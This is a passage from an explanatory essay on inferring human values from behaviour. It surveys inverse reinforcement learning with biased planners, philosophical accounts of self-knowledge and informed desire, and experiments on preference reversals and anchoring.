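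Knowing the bias doesn't always remove the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that for people who discount hyperbolically, IRL generally can't recover enough of the reward function to identify the best policy. For example, one customer might get a pleasure of 1 from a doughnut and no regret, while another gets a pleasure of 4 followed one step later by a regret of 6. If both discount hyperbolically with $k = 1$, the doughnut feels worth 1 to each of them at the counter, since $4 - 6/2 = 1$, so they buy it equally often. But the second customer loses 2 overall, so they would be better off without it.

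An observer who sees the two customers only at the counter can never tell them apart. Seeing them choose a route two steps earlier would help, because at that point the doughnut feels worth 0.33 to the first customer and −0.17 to the second. This is why the sophisticated walker's detour is useful evidence.

### Plans that fail

People also make mistakes because they stop thinking too soon. Noisy rationality describes this badly because it assumes that a person has worked out the value of every action and then occasionally slips. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues instead model the error as part of planning. Their simulated person searches through possible moves up to a randomly drawn limit, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then plans again from where she ends up. The observer keeps a set of guesses,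 each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match each new move.

One of their test environments is a maze of locked doors, in which each key works once and the goal is one of three gems. In one run, the person uses her only key on a door that takes her closer to the blue gem, when she should first have collected two other keys. She can no longer reach the gem, but the observer still infers that she wanted it. A method that assumes people always reach their goals could not make this inference. Infants seem to make a similar inference at 18 months, when they offer to help adults whose plans have failed.

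The researchers asked eight people to judge the goal at intervals in ten such runs, six of which involved poor or failed plans. The new method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the people's average judgements, against 0.51 for a standard Bayesian method that assumed noisy rationality. In one run the person turned back for a key she had missed, and the standard method kept favouring the wrong gem, because noisy rationality makes it quite likely that someone will simply undo her last few steps.

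The accuracy results are more mixed. This table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three-quarters of the person's moves.

| Task and number of possible goals | Limited-planning model | Standard method | Standard method, shown the moves in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi (3) | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 91% | 56% | 96% |
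| Attacking computer servers (20) | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The standard method did no better than chance in two of the tasks, mostly because it had to work out the best plan from every position and ran out of time. When the researchers gave it the positions that would matter in advance, it ranked the true goal first more often than the new method did in all four tasks, though usually with less confidence. So the new method's large gains came mainly from needing less computation.

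Most of these runs came from simulated people, many of whom planned exactly as the method assumed. With five real people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues got the goal right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with the blocks, so the method doesn't need a perfect model of the planner. The researchers name its reliance on a short list of possible goals as a limitation, and nobody could write such a list for Maya's life.

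### Biases that help the observer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased people can be easier to understand than rational ones when the observer knows the bias, although one might expect them to be harder.

Suppose a driver has to merge into a lane between two other cars. If she plans far enough ahead, she merges the same way however much she cares about speed, so her driving doesn't reveal how much she cares. If she plans only a short way ahead, she merges normally when she cares less about speed, but tries to overtake the car in front by going off the road when she cares a lot. In a simulation with four possible reward functions, the observer typically assigned the true one a probability of about 50% when the driver looked three steps ahead, but only 25%, no better than guessing, when she looked seven steps ahead.

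Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments a perfectly rational person's behaviour carries no information about her rewards, while the behaviour of a person with a suitable bias reveals them completely. Noisy rationality can also make behaviour more informative, because a person's errors show how close her options are in value.

To cover many biases systematically, the researchers started from the equation that a rational planner solves and changed one part at a time. Replacing the best action with a noisy choice gives noisy rationality. Distorting the transition probabilities gives optimism or an illusion of control over chance. Transforming the rewards gives loss aversion, and changing the discounting gives short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting. The researchers simulated people with each bias in 20 random environments, with 64 possible reward functions in each. For every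 type of bias except loss aversion, there was at least one strength at which the behaviour was more informative about the reward function than perfectly rational behaviour, and moderate optimism was the most informative.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But in their simulations, the observer knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was. When the observer wrongly assumed the person was noisily rational, the inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

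### Learning the biases from data

An observer isn't told which bias a person has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The likely explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks take. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. The paper adds that nobody would want a machine to delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

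"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) tries to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. The planner is a neural network that takes a maze and a set of rewards and produces a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policies match a person's. To infer rewards in a new maze, the method holds the network fixed and adjusts the rewards until the network produces the policy the person followed there.

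Learning both a person's planner and their rewards from behaviour requires assumptions, because any reward function fits any policy under some planner. Shah and colleagues tried two versions, both of which assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. The first also assumed that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the mazes and can learn the planner from those. The second instead assumed that the person is close to optimal, so the researchers first trained the network to copy a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

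They tested both methods on 12 simulated people, including naive and sophisticated discounters, short-sighted planners, and people overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations in 14-by-14-square mazes. The score is how much of the possible reward a machine would collect for the person if it planned with the inferred reward function.

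| What the observer does | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learns the planner from mazes with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns the planner, starting from near-optimality | 86% |
| Learns the planner with neither assumption | 3% |

Learning the biases therefore helped, but it relied on a neural network, which is only an approximate planner. With a perfectly rational person, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the reward, while the version that learned from known rewards recovered 87%. The exact algorithm also beat the learned planners for every biased person who made no random errors, even though it had the wrong model of them. It failed badly with some of the people who did make random errors, recovering only 9% for one who was otherwise rational. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable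 future, machines will need a compromise between learning biases and assuming them.

The last row of the table shows that the method that used neither assumption predicted behaviour best. For the perfectly rational person, it predicted 72% of moves correctly in mazes with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 62 to 64% for the two successful methods. The exact algorithm recovered nearly all the reward but predicted only 26% of moves, partly because many squares have several equally good moves, which makes individual moves hard to predict. Even so, anyone choosing the method that best predicted behaviour would have picked the one that learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

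### Someone who is still learning what she likes

Some mistakes disappear with experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose film viewer tries many genres before discovering thrillers, work out what an observer can learn from someone like her. Their weaker assumption is that her average regret vanishes. If $a^\star$ is the best genre for her and $a_t$ is the one she watches on evening $t$, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R(a^\star) - R(a_t)\big) \;\longrightarrow\; 0 \quad \text{as the number of evenings } T \text{ grows}$$

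An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by assuming that her favourite genre is the one she watched last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, recommending that genre each evening loses at most 1 more in total than her own choices do. But the observer still can't learn the sizes of her rewards. Suppose she watches thrillers every evening from the start. Her regret is zero if she likes only thrillers, and it is also zero if she likes every genre equally. The observer can't tell these two cases apart, however many evenings she is observed, so any guess about her rewards will be far from the truth in at least one of them.

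If she is instead noisily rational, with estimates of her own rewards that converge on the truth, the observer can use the share of evenings $p(a)$ that she spends on each of $n$ genres. If we fix the total of the rewards at zero, the estimate is

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} \log p(a')\Big)$$

If $\beta = 1$ and she spends 60% of her evenings on thrillers, 30% on comedies and 10% on documentaries, the estimated rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The error comes from the observer's limited sample and from her own early misjudgements. If she learns reasonably fast, both parts shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. She has to try every genre at least once, because the formula doesn't work for a genre she has never watched.

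When her choices also affect which situations she faces next, the same method recovers the value of each action, $Q$, rather than the immediate reward, so the ambiguity between indifferent Maya and sporty Maya remains. The result also requires that her choices eventually reflect accurate estimates of those values, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge doesn't fit people with limited ability to plan.

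Some people may never learn which option is best. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a person with confirmation bias, who discounts bad experiences with an option she already believes is good. They prove that, with some probability, she settles on an inferior option and stays with it for ever. Her expected regret therefore grows in proportion to time, so neither of the assumptions about learners applies to her.

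### Foresight that changes with the situation

Most of these models assume a person has one fixed bias, but the same driver may plan far ahead on an empty road and only a moment ahead in traffic. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) model this with a single reward function and several planners, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps. Another component learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

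The method was applied to records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On episodes left out of its training data, it correctly predicted 65% of actions in the crossing task and 72% in the highway task. A standard method that assumes people have unlimited foresight correctly predicted 55% and 63%. Copying the behaviour without inferring any rewards did better than both, at 69% and 79%.

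The improvement in inferring what people want is smaller than these numbers suggest. The rewards inferred by the new method correlated at about 0.75 and 0.86 with those from the standard method, about as well as repeated runs of the same method agreed with each other. The new method also gives all the planners equal weight when it infers the rewards, and only afterwards learns how foresight varies. It therefore mostly adds a better account of how people plan. Because these were real people, their true rewards weren't available to check the results against.

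Some evidence suggests that the inferred foresight reflects something real about the participants. In the crossing task, people whose foresight varied less reported more anxiety, although the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. In the highway task, people whose foresight changed more near other cars were more impulsive, but this measure of change did not reproduce well across training runs.

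### Who decides what counts as a mistake

People who think that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes can accept all of these results. They reply that each method works because someone has already decided what counts as a mistake. Evans and colleagues, for example, take the walker's real preference to be her preference before discounting. That makes the doughnut a lapse, but her route doesn't show that what she wanted when she set out reflects her values better than what she wanted when she was hungry outside the shop. Shah and colleagues had to assume that people act nearly optimally or that the observer already knows some of their rewards. Without either assumption, they recovered almost nothing.

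Sometimes this decision is easy to defend. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tests a way of training language models on biased human feedback. A second language model estimates the probability $D$ that bias influenced each human choice, and the method then sets that choice's reliability to

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(\theta - D)}}$$

where $c$ and $\theta$ are adjustable settings. With $c = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, while one with an 80% probability gets 0.05 and hardly counts. Models trained this way picked the unbiased answer more often, even when most of the training labels favoured the biased one.

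The test questions had right answers, however. In one famous example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Probability theory shows that they are wrong, but there is no such theory of whether Bob should smoke. A language model that flagged his choices as biased would be applying somebody's view of smoking. Even on questions with right answers, the judge wasn't always reliable, and for some types of bias the researchers had to use a small set of labelled examples to reverse its verdicts.

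Biechy and colleagues give a precise version of the difficulty. Suppose half of a diner's good meals strike her as bad. A restaurant that is good 60% of the time then affects her like one that is good 30% of the time. They prove that her choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased diner in a town with worse restaurants, so an observer who sees only where she eats can't tell the two diners apart, however long he watches.

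An observer who can intervene can learn more. If he arranges several bad meals at a diner's favourite restaurant, she will stop going if she is unbiased but keep returning if she has strong confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test identifies confirmation bias after a limited number of bad meals. It can't distinguish the first diner from an unbiased one, because both react to bad meals in the same way. Even if the observer could taste the food and found it excellent, he would still have to decide whether she had misjudged a good meal or just hadn't enjoyed it.

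Chan and colleagues ran into the same problem when designing their experiments. They used simulated people partly because they had no independent way to know a real person's reward function. If they had asked volunteers for their preferences, they would have needed to know which biases affected the answers.

Defenders of bias modelling can reply that some of these judgements are hardly controversial. Few people would insist that Alice doesn't want her paper written, and she would probably be pleased if a machine helped her start. But Bob might lock his cigarettes in a drawer every morning, give the key to a friend, and ask for it back in the evening. A model with hyperbolic discounting treats the morning decision as his real preference and the evening request as temptation. Another model could treat the evening request as his real preference and the morning decision as passing worry about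 his health. Both would predict equally well when he asks for the key, but they imply different answers about whether his friend should give it to him.

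## The view that people's own self-understanding should define their values

Bob's friend could ask Bob. If Bob says that his evening request for the key is a lapse and that his friend should ignore it, he supplies the normative assumption that his behaviour couldn't provide. Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that every reward function fits every policy, has developed this idea since 2018. He proposes that people's own judgement should determine which of their actions reflect their values and which are mistakes.

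### Where the number goes in

Armstrong's example is the experiment in which people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. In the first of two 2018 posts that share the title *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, he describes an agent who sees an object $X$, hears a random number $r$, and offers to pay

$$\tfrac34 V(X) + \tfrac14 r$$

where $V(X)$ is a valuation that doesn't depend on the number. Suppose Nora values a box of chocolates at \$12. She will offer \$19 after hearing the number 40, and \$10 after hearing the number 4.

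When a number someone has just seen changes the price they offer for something, the prices alone don't show that this is a mistake. In *Anchoring vs Taste* (2019), Armstrong imagines someone who watches a film scene in which a wheel stops at a number, and who then offers £1 for a bar of chocolate if the number was £0.01 and £3 if it was £100. In a different scene she learns whether the bar contains nuts, and she offers £1 if it doesn't and £3 if it does. Most of us would say that the wheel biased her and that she likes nuts, but the change in price is the same.

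Armstrong first suggests looking inside the agent. Suppose Nora's valuation is the average of three numbers, based on how much she needs the chocolates, how she feels when she sees them, and how they compare with similar things. If the random number affects her estimate of need or the comparison, Armstrong would treat that effect as noise, because the number has no bearing on either. If it affects her feelings, there is a weak case for calling the effect a preference. A scream would affect her feelings too, and perhaps she gets some pleasure from naming a price close to a number she has just heard.

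One reader objected that an observer could distinguish these cases from the outside by trying enough different inputs. Armstrong replied that this works only because his imaginary agents are simple, and that with real people a brain scan might add information in practice.

He accepts that the theorem still applies, since any reward function can fit any behaviour if paired with the right internal program, just as it can with the right planner. Somebody has to decide that a number used to calculate need is an error. The rule is also doubtful for feelings, because a woman who is afraid of flying may wish she weren't.

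### What Nora thinks she is doing

Armstrong thought this first suggestion lacked a principled justification, and he offered one in the second *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* post. People plan ahead, so they need a model of what they will do. Suppose Nora expects to offer \$12 for the chocolates whatever number she hears. Her forecast is off by \$7 in one case and \$2 in the other. Armstrong argues that the forecast could still be the correct model of her values, which would make the number's influence a bias.

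If someone's self-model leaves out a preference, that by itself is weak evidence that the preference is a bias. Nora might believe that she doesn't care about nuts when she actually enjoys them and pays more for them. It would be odd to call that enjoyment a bias just because she hasn't noticed it.

The second half of Armstrong's example deals with this better. In it, Nora can arrange in advance not to hear the number. She always does this when she knows about the number's effect, and never when she doesn't. So she seems to oppose the effect. By contrast, if she found out that nuts raise the price she offers, she would hardly arrange never to learn which bars contain them.

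Armstrong then proposes defining a person's reward function as the one they model themselves as having. The theorem concerned policies, and two people could behave identically in every situation while having different models of themselves. The definition is still a normative assumption, but it leaves Nora to judge what counts as a mistake in each case.

This view also allows the same behaviour to be a bias in one person but not in another. In *Three anchorings* (2018), Armstrong predicts that people will pay less for chocolates if the seller is rude, and expects disagreement about whether this is a bias. By his definition, the lower price reflects the values of a buyer who thinks a rude seller deserves less, but it is a bias in a buyer who is ashamed of being so petty.

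### Preferences about preferences

The ashamed buyer has a meta-preference, which is a preference about her own preferences. In an earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong suggested that something should count as a bias only if the person agrees, at some level, with calling it one.

The levels matter because general principles have exceptions. In one story, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser chose apple pie over blueberry, heard that there was also cherry, and switched to blueberry. Most people wouldn't want an option they reject to affect their choices like that. But someone who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake is also influenced by a slice she rejects. She would probably stand by her choice, because she has a preference about when to apply her own principle.

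In that post, the higher level always overrides the lower one. In Armstrong's later research agenda, meta-preferences instead raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. The agenda's basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison in someone's head that varies one thing and holds the rest fixed, such as being rich rather than poor. The machine would find these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind, then combine the preferences into one reward function.

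Suppose Bob's wish to smoke has a weight of 5, his wish to be healthy has a weight of 3, and his meta-preference that cravings count for less has a weight of 4. Subtracting 4 from the wish to smoke leaves 1, so the wish to be healthy outweighs it. If the meta-preference had a weight of only 1, the wish to smoke would outweigh the wish to be healthy by 4 to 3.

Armstrong works through a longer example in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins, cares more about the cubes, and has some awkward preferences about objects on a conveyor belt. It also has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, and this is strong enough to remove the conveyor-belt preferences entirely. A weaker meta-preference for treating eggs and cubes alike brings the values the robot places on them closer together without making them equal.

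The results depend on how accurate the weights are. One reader pointed out that people may find it hard to use a consistent scale when answering questions about very large and very small values, and may not realise this. In Bob's case, such an error could determine whether the machine buys him cigarettes.

### What a better model of Bob can correct

If Bob's self-model defines his values, it is not obvious what a machine's better model of him could correct.

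It can correct his forecasts, because he has no special authority on how many cigarettes he will smoke. How well people predict their own behaviour is a question for experiments. But a wrong forecast doesn't make him wrong about his values. Nora's \$12 could likewise be a good account of what the chocolates are worth to her even if she ends up offering a different amount.

A person can also want better forecasts of their future preferences to count. In Armstrong's example, a robot expects not to mind whether it or a second robot does the sorting, but once at work, it wants to achieve at least as much as the other one. If it has a strong meta-preference for relying on its later judgement, the method uses what it will want instead of what it expected to want.

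Bob can also be wrong about what causes his behaviour. Giving up coffee might show him that stress isn't the reason he smokes. Learning this could change what he wants, as learning about the number changed what Nora wanted, but he would decide how to respond.

A person's values are different from other facts about him, according to an argument that the philosopher Richard Moran made in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), Moran distinguishes two kinds of question that people ask about their own minds. Someone who wonders what he feels about an old friend may be asking what Moran calls a theoretical question, trying to discover a feeling he already has. Someone who asks himself what he is going to do now has a deliberative question, which he answers by making a decision.

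Beliefs often work in the second way. If we ask Bob whether he believes his neighbours own a dog, he will think about the neighbours, not about himself. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), Moran explains why Bob can reasonably answer a question about his own mind this way. When Bob weighs the evidence and concludes that they own a dog, he thereby comes to believe it. An observer can reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, but that would not determine what Bob believes.

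If the same is true of values, Bob can answer the question "Do you want to stop smoking?" by considering whether stopping is worth it. His answer is then partly a commitment. A machine's forecast that he will smoke tomorrow doesn't refute his answer, just as a forecast that he will break a promise doesn't show that he never made it.

Moran uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who struggles to keep his resolution to quit. The gambler has to be realistic about what he is likely to do, and if he relies on his resolution he may be ignoring his record. But he is also answerable for what he does, so he may be making an excuse if he cites that record.

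Moran thinks people have this authority only when their reasons actually determine their attitudes, a capacity he calls "partial, fragile, and imperfect". Someone with a phobia, for example, knows that her fear doesn't respond to her judgement about what is dangerous. People also rationalise, reaching conclusions that have little to do with what they really think. Bob's behaviour is therefore still relevant. If he had vowed every January for 20 years to stop smoking and never skipped a cigarette, we might doubt that his vows determine his attitude to smoking. But he locks the packet in a drawer every morning, which suggests that they do.

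Even when Bob has this authority, it doesn't extend to everything a reward function specifies. He can commit himself to putting his health first, but if he says he would be happier without cigarettes, he is making a prediction, and the machine's prediction may be more accurate. His commitment also doesn't set numerical weights, since he can't make his health worth three times as much to him as smoking by deciding that it is.

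### Self-models that conflict, change or leave things out

Bob would probably also give his friend one account of his values in the morning and another in the evening. Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists many such conflicts. An addict may want to keep taking a drug that, before he was addicted, he would have wanted never to touch, and young people often don't want the preferences they can expect to have when they are old. A definition of values based on self-models has to specify which self-model counts.

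A reader of the second *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* post gave the example of a philosopher who takes heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether it satisfies his deepest preferences, even though the experience stays the same. He might change his mind after introspection, a philosophical argument or looking at brain scans, and he may never know when he has finished revising his view. Armstrong replied that whether a drive is a value or a bias is indeterminate in principle, but we can make some good judgements in practice.

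Asking people what they value can also change the answer. Moran discusses a rake who is ashamed of something he has done, then takes comfort in his shame because it shows that he is a fairly decent man. When he uses his shame to decide whether he should still feel so ashamed, he unsettles the feeling he is relying on as evidence. An observer could ask the same question without disturbing that feeling. Armstrong suggests that a machine could avoid influencing people by relying on data it can't affect, such as their behaviour over the past year. But to learn their meta-preferences, it might have to work out what they would have said if asked, and the result could depend on which questions it imagines.

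People's accounts of what they want are also often incomplete. Some methods assume that a person knows their true reward function and is helping the machine learn it. In *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, Armstrong imagines such a machine asking someone what she really wants. She says money, and confirms it when the machine asks if she is sure. The machine then maximises her money, with disastrous results. If it instead treated "money" as shorthand for a collection of partial preferences, it would ask what she would think of having plenty of money but being unable to buy anything and being despised by everyone.

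Taken literally, the definition has the same problem. If she models herself as wanting money, money is her reward function. She would reject that conclusion as soon as she heard the follow-up question, which suggests that the definition should use how she would see herself after thinking about it.

### What Bob would want if he knew more

Philosophers had already developed this idea. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines a second version of him, Lonnie-Plus, who reasons perfectly and has full information about Lonnie and his circumstances.

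Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. The answer is clear fluids, so they are good for Lonnie. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself is irrelevant because his needs can differ from Lonnie's. He already knows everything, for example, so he has no use for more information, which Lonnie might need badly.

Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body and situation make clear fluids good for him, and that the wishes of Lonnie-Plus reflect those facts. The same facts explain why another traveller, Tad, who drinks clear fluids, soon perks up while Lonnie remains listless. A machine that models Bob better than he models himself could apply this account by working out what Bob would want if he knew everything in its model.

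Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to artificial intelligence. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision, and having box B his volition. He proposed that a very powerful machine should act on the wishes people would share if "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, these hypothetical people would also know everything the machine knows and know themselves perfectly.

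Some extrapolations go much further than others. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation because Fred would need a lot of persuading to accept it. In a long-distance extrapolation, Fred wouldn't understand the conclusion.

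Yudkowsky thinks distant extrapolations of what people want should count more as warnings than as instructions. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. He also thinks people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering.

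Correcting beliefs is enough for Fred and the diamond, but it may not help Bob, who already knows that smoking is bad for him. It also requires separating beliefs from values first. Yudkowsky discusses this in a comment on an essay, co-written by crazy88, about his proposal. If someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, an accurate model of her will predict that she drinks it. Yudkowsky hopes that a machine could separate her values from her beliefs, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and see what she would then choose. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't provide that separation. Her self-model might provide it, if she thinks of herself as wanting water.

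### Whether the better-informed Bob speaks for Bob

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person may have no reason to care what their fully informed self would want. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self would need empathy to understand fully how this makes them feel. If the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care what that self wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would like it.

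This objection is awkward for anyone who wants people's own self-understanding to define their values. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind such theories: the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own goals. The adviser's standards may be more alien to Bob's goals the more the adviser differs from him.

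Railton answers that people do care what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed. Someone who already suspects that a desire is misguided will presumably doubt it more if she learns that her fully informed self wouldn't want her to have it. Norlin regards this as an empirical question. He adds that Rosati's criticism applies to advisers who know everything, and that Rosati might accept one who knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), replies that a person's ideals about who to become are already part of what motivates her. On that view, if the tactless woman wants to be kinder, her empathetic adviser represents an ideal she already has.

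Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, applies this objection to things that people value for their own sake. David is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know that there is a music festival nearby. If he already loves music, we can explain why his informed self would send him there, but the explanation relies on what he wants now, and Railton wanted an account that was independent of David's own attitudes. If David feels nothing for music, and only his informed self would love it, it is unclear why that gives David a reason to go. Zhuang thinks the account becomes circular if only the informed David can tell what is good for him. A machine designed only to help David can accept the explanation in the first case, because helping him doesn't require his values to be independent of his mind. The second case is harder, and it raises Rosati's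 objection again.

Rosati also doubted that a fully informed adviser is possible. Suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either fully, she would have to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it might have no character of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin responds that Rosati hasn't shown that such an adviser is impossible, only that it is hard to imagine.

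The essay co-written by crazy88 also describes David Sobel's 1994 objection that people's outlooks change, so a person has a different idealised self to advise them for each moment of their life. The Bob who locks the drawer and the Bob who asks for the key might still disagree even if both knew everything. The essay suggests simulating many such versions of a person and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. It argues that this needn't define what is good for Bob, as long as it gives a machine a reasonable estimate.

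Sobel also worried that idealised versions of Bob might find his actual life so limited compared with their own that they would judge him better off dead. The parliament doesn't obviously remove this worry. Someone also has to choose its members, and if most of the lives open to Bob would drive him insane, a parliament picked at random would have an insane majority.

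## The view that there may be no single true reward to find

If the Bob who locks the drawer and the Bob who asks for the key would still disagree after learning everything relevant, there may be no further fact about what Bob wants. Most of the methods described so far assume that a person has one true reward function and that the problem is finding it. Some psychologists, economists and philosophers doubt this, because they think people construct many of their preferences only when they have to choose, and that the preferences they construct depend on how someone asks the question.

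### Bets that people choose but price lower

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. Both are worth about \$3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for the right to play each one.

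If each bet has a single value to a person, she should put the higher price on the bet she chooses. But 127 of the students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Random error does not explain the reversals well. If each student had one underlying preference and made errors equally often when choosing and when pricing, reversals in the two directions would be equally common. But students chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot 42.5% of the time, and did the opposite 3.1% of the time. They also rated their preference for the safe bet at about 3 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), whether or not their prices later contradicted it. This is evidence against the possibility that most students really preferred the long shot and chose almost at random.

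Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. To price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the probabilities.

The pattern held when 14 other students played for real money and made every decision three times. Six reversed their preferences at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

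In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded, one student had chosen the safe bet all three times, yet his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then own neither bet and be 150 points poorer, and the trader could repeat the cycle. The researchers tried to persuade 11 students to remove their inconsistencies. Six changed an answer fairly readily, three did so only after hearing about a money pump like this one, and two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt. The nine who changed their answers may have corrected a mistake about what they wanted, or they may have formed a consistent preference for the first time.

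### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Armstrong's example of a bias, the social security experiment, is the first of six in Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), *Coherent Arbitrariness*. The researchers asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. The students knew they might have to buy something. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of \$56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered \$16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball.

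Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise that people could hear before pricing it, to rule out the possibility that the students just didn't know how much they would enjoy a keyboard. They played 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream to 132 people, and asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60, and the gap did not close over nine rounds. Both groups raised their prices by similar proportions for longer noises.

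Competition didn't remove the influence of the opening question either. When people bid against each other to hear the noise, bids converged within each group, but the price differed between groups. The average payment was 8 cents in groups that began with a question about 10 cents, and 59 cents in groups that began with a question about \$1.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from \$5 to \$30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If she happens to say yes when asked whether she would pay \$25, she remembers her answer and reasons that a better bottle must be worth more. Her later answers are consistent with the first one, but the first could easily have been different.

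This is troubling for IRL. An observer who started watching after the first question would see the person ask for more money for more noise and rarely contradict herself, so a reward function would fit her behaviour well. But if the first question had been different, a different reward function would have fit equally well.

In another of the experiments, the starting number changed the price people put on the noise but not its rank in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and running out of toothpaste. People may therefore know which things they dislike more without knowing what avoiding them is worth in money. The starting number also mattered when no money was involved. In the last experiment, people chose between the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. On average they would put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink if they were first asked about one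 minute, and 162 seconds if they were first asked about three. Later experiments with random starting numbers have not always reproduced the effect, even with large samples, so its size is uncertain.

### The inner rational agent

Many economists respond to such findings by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe one proposal for a doctor whose unconscious patient once gave conflicting answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model that includes the patient's aversion to losses and distorted sense of probability, sets both biases to zero, and uses what remains to choose a treatment. This is much like inferring Alice's interest in her paper by modelling her procrastination.

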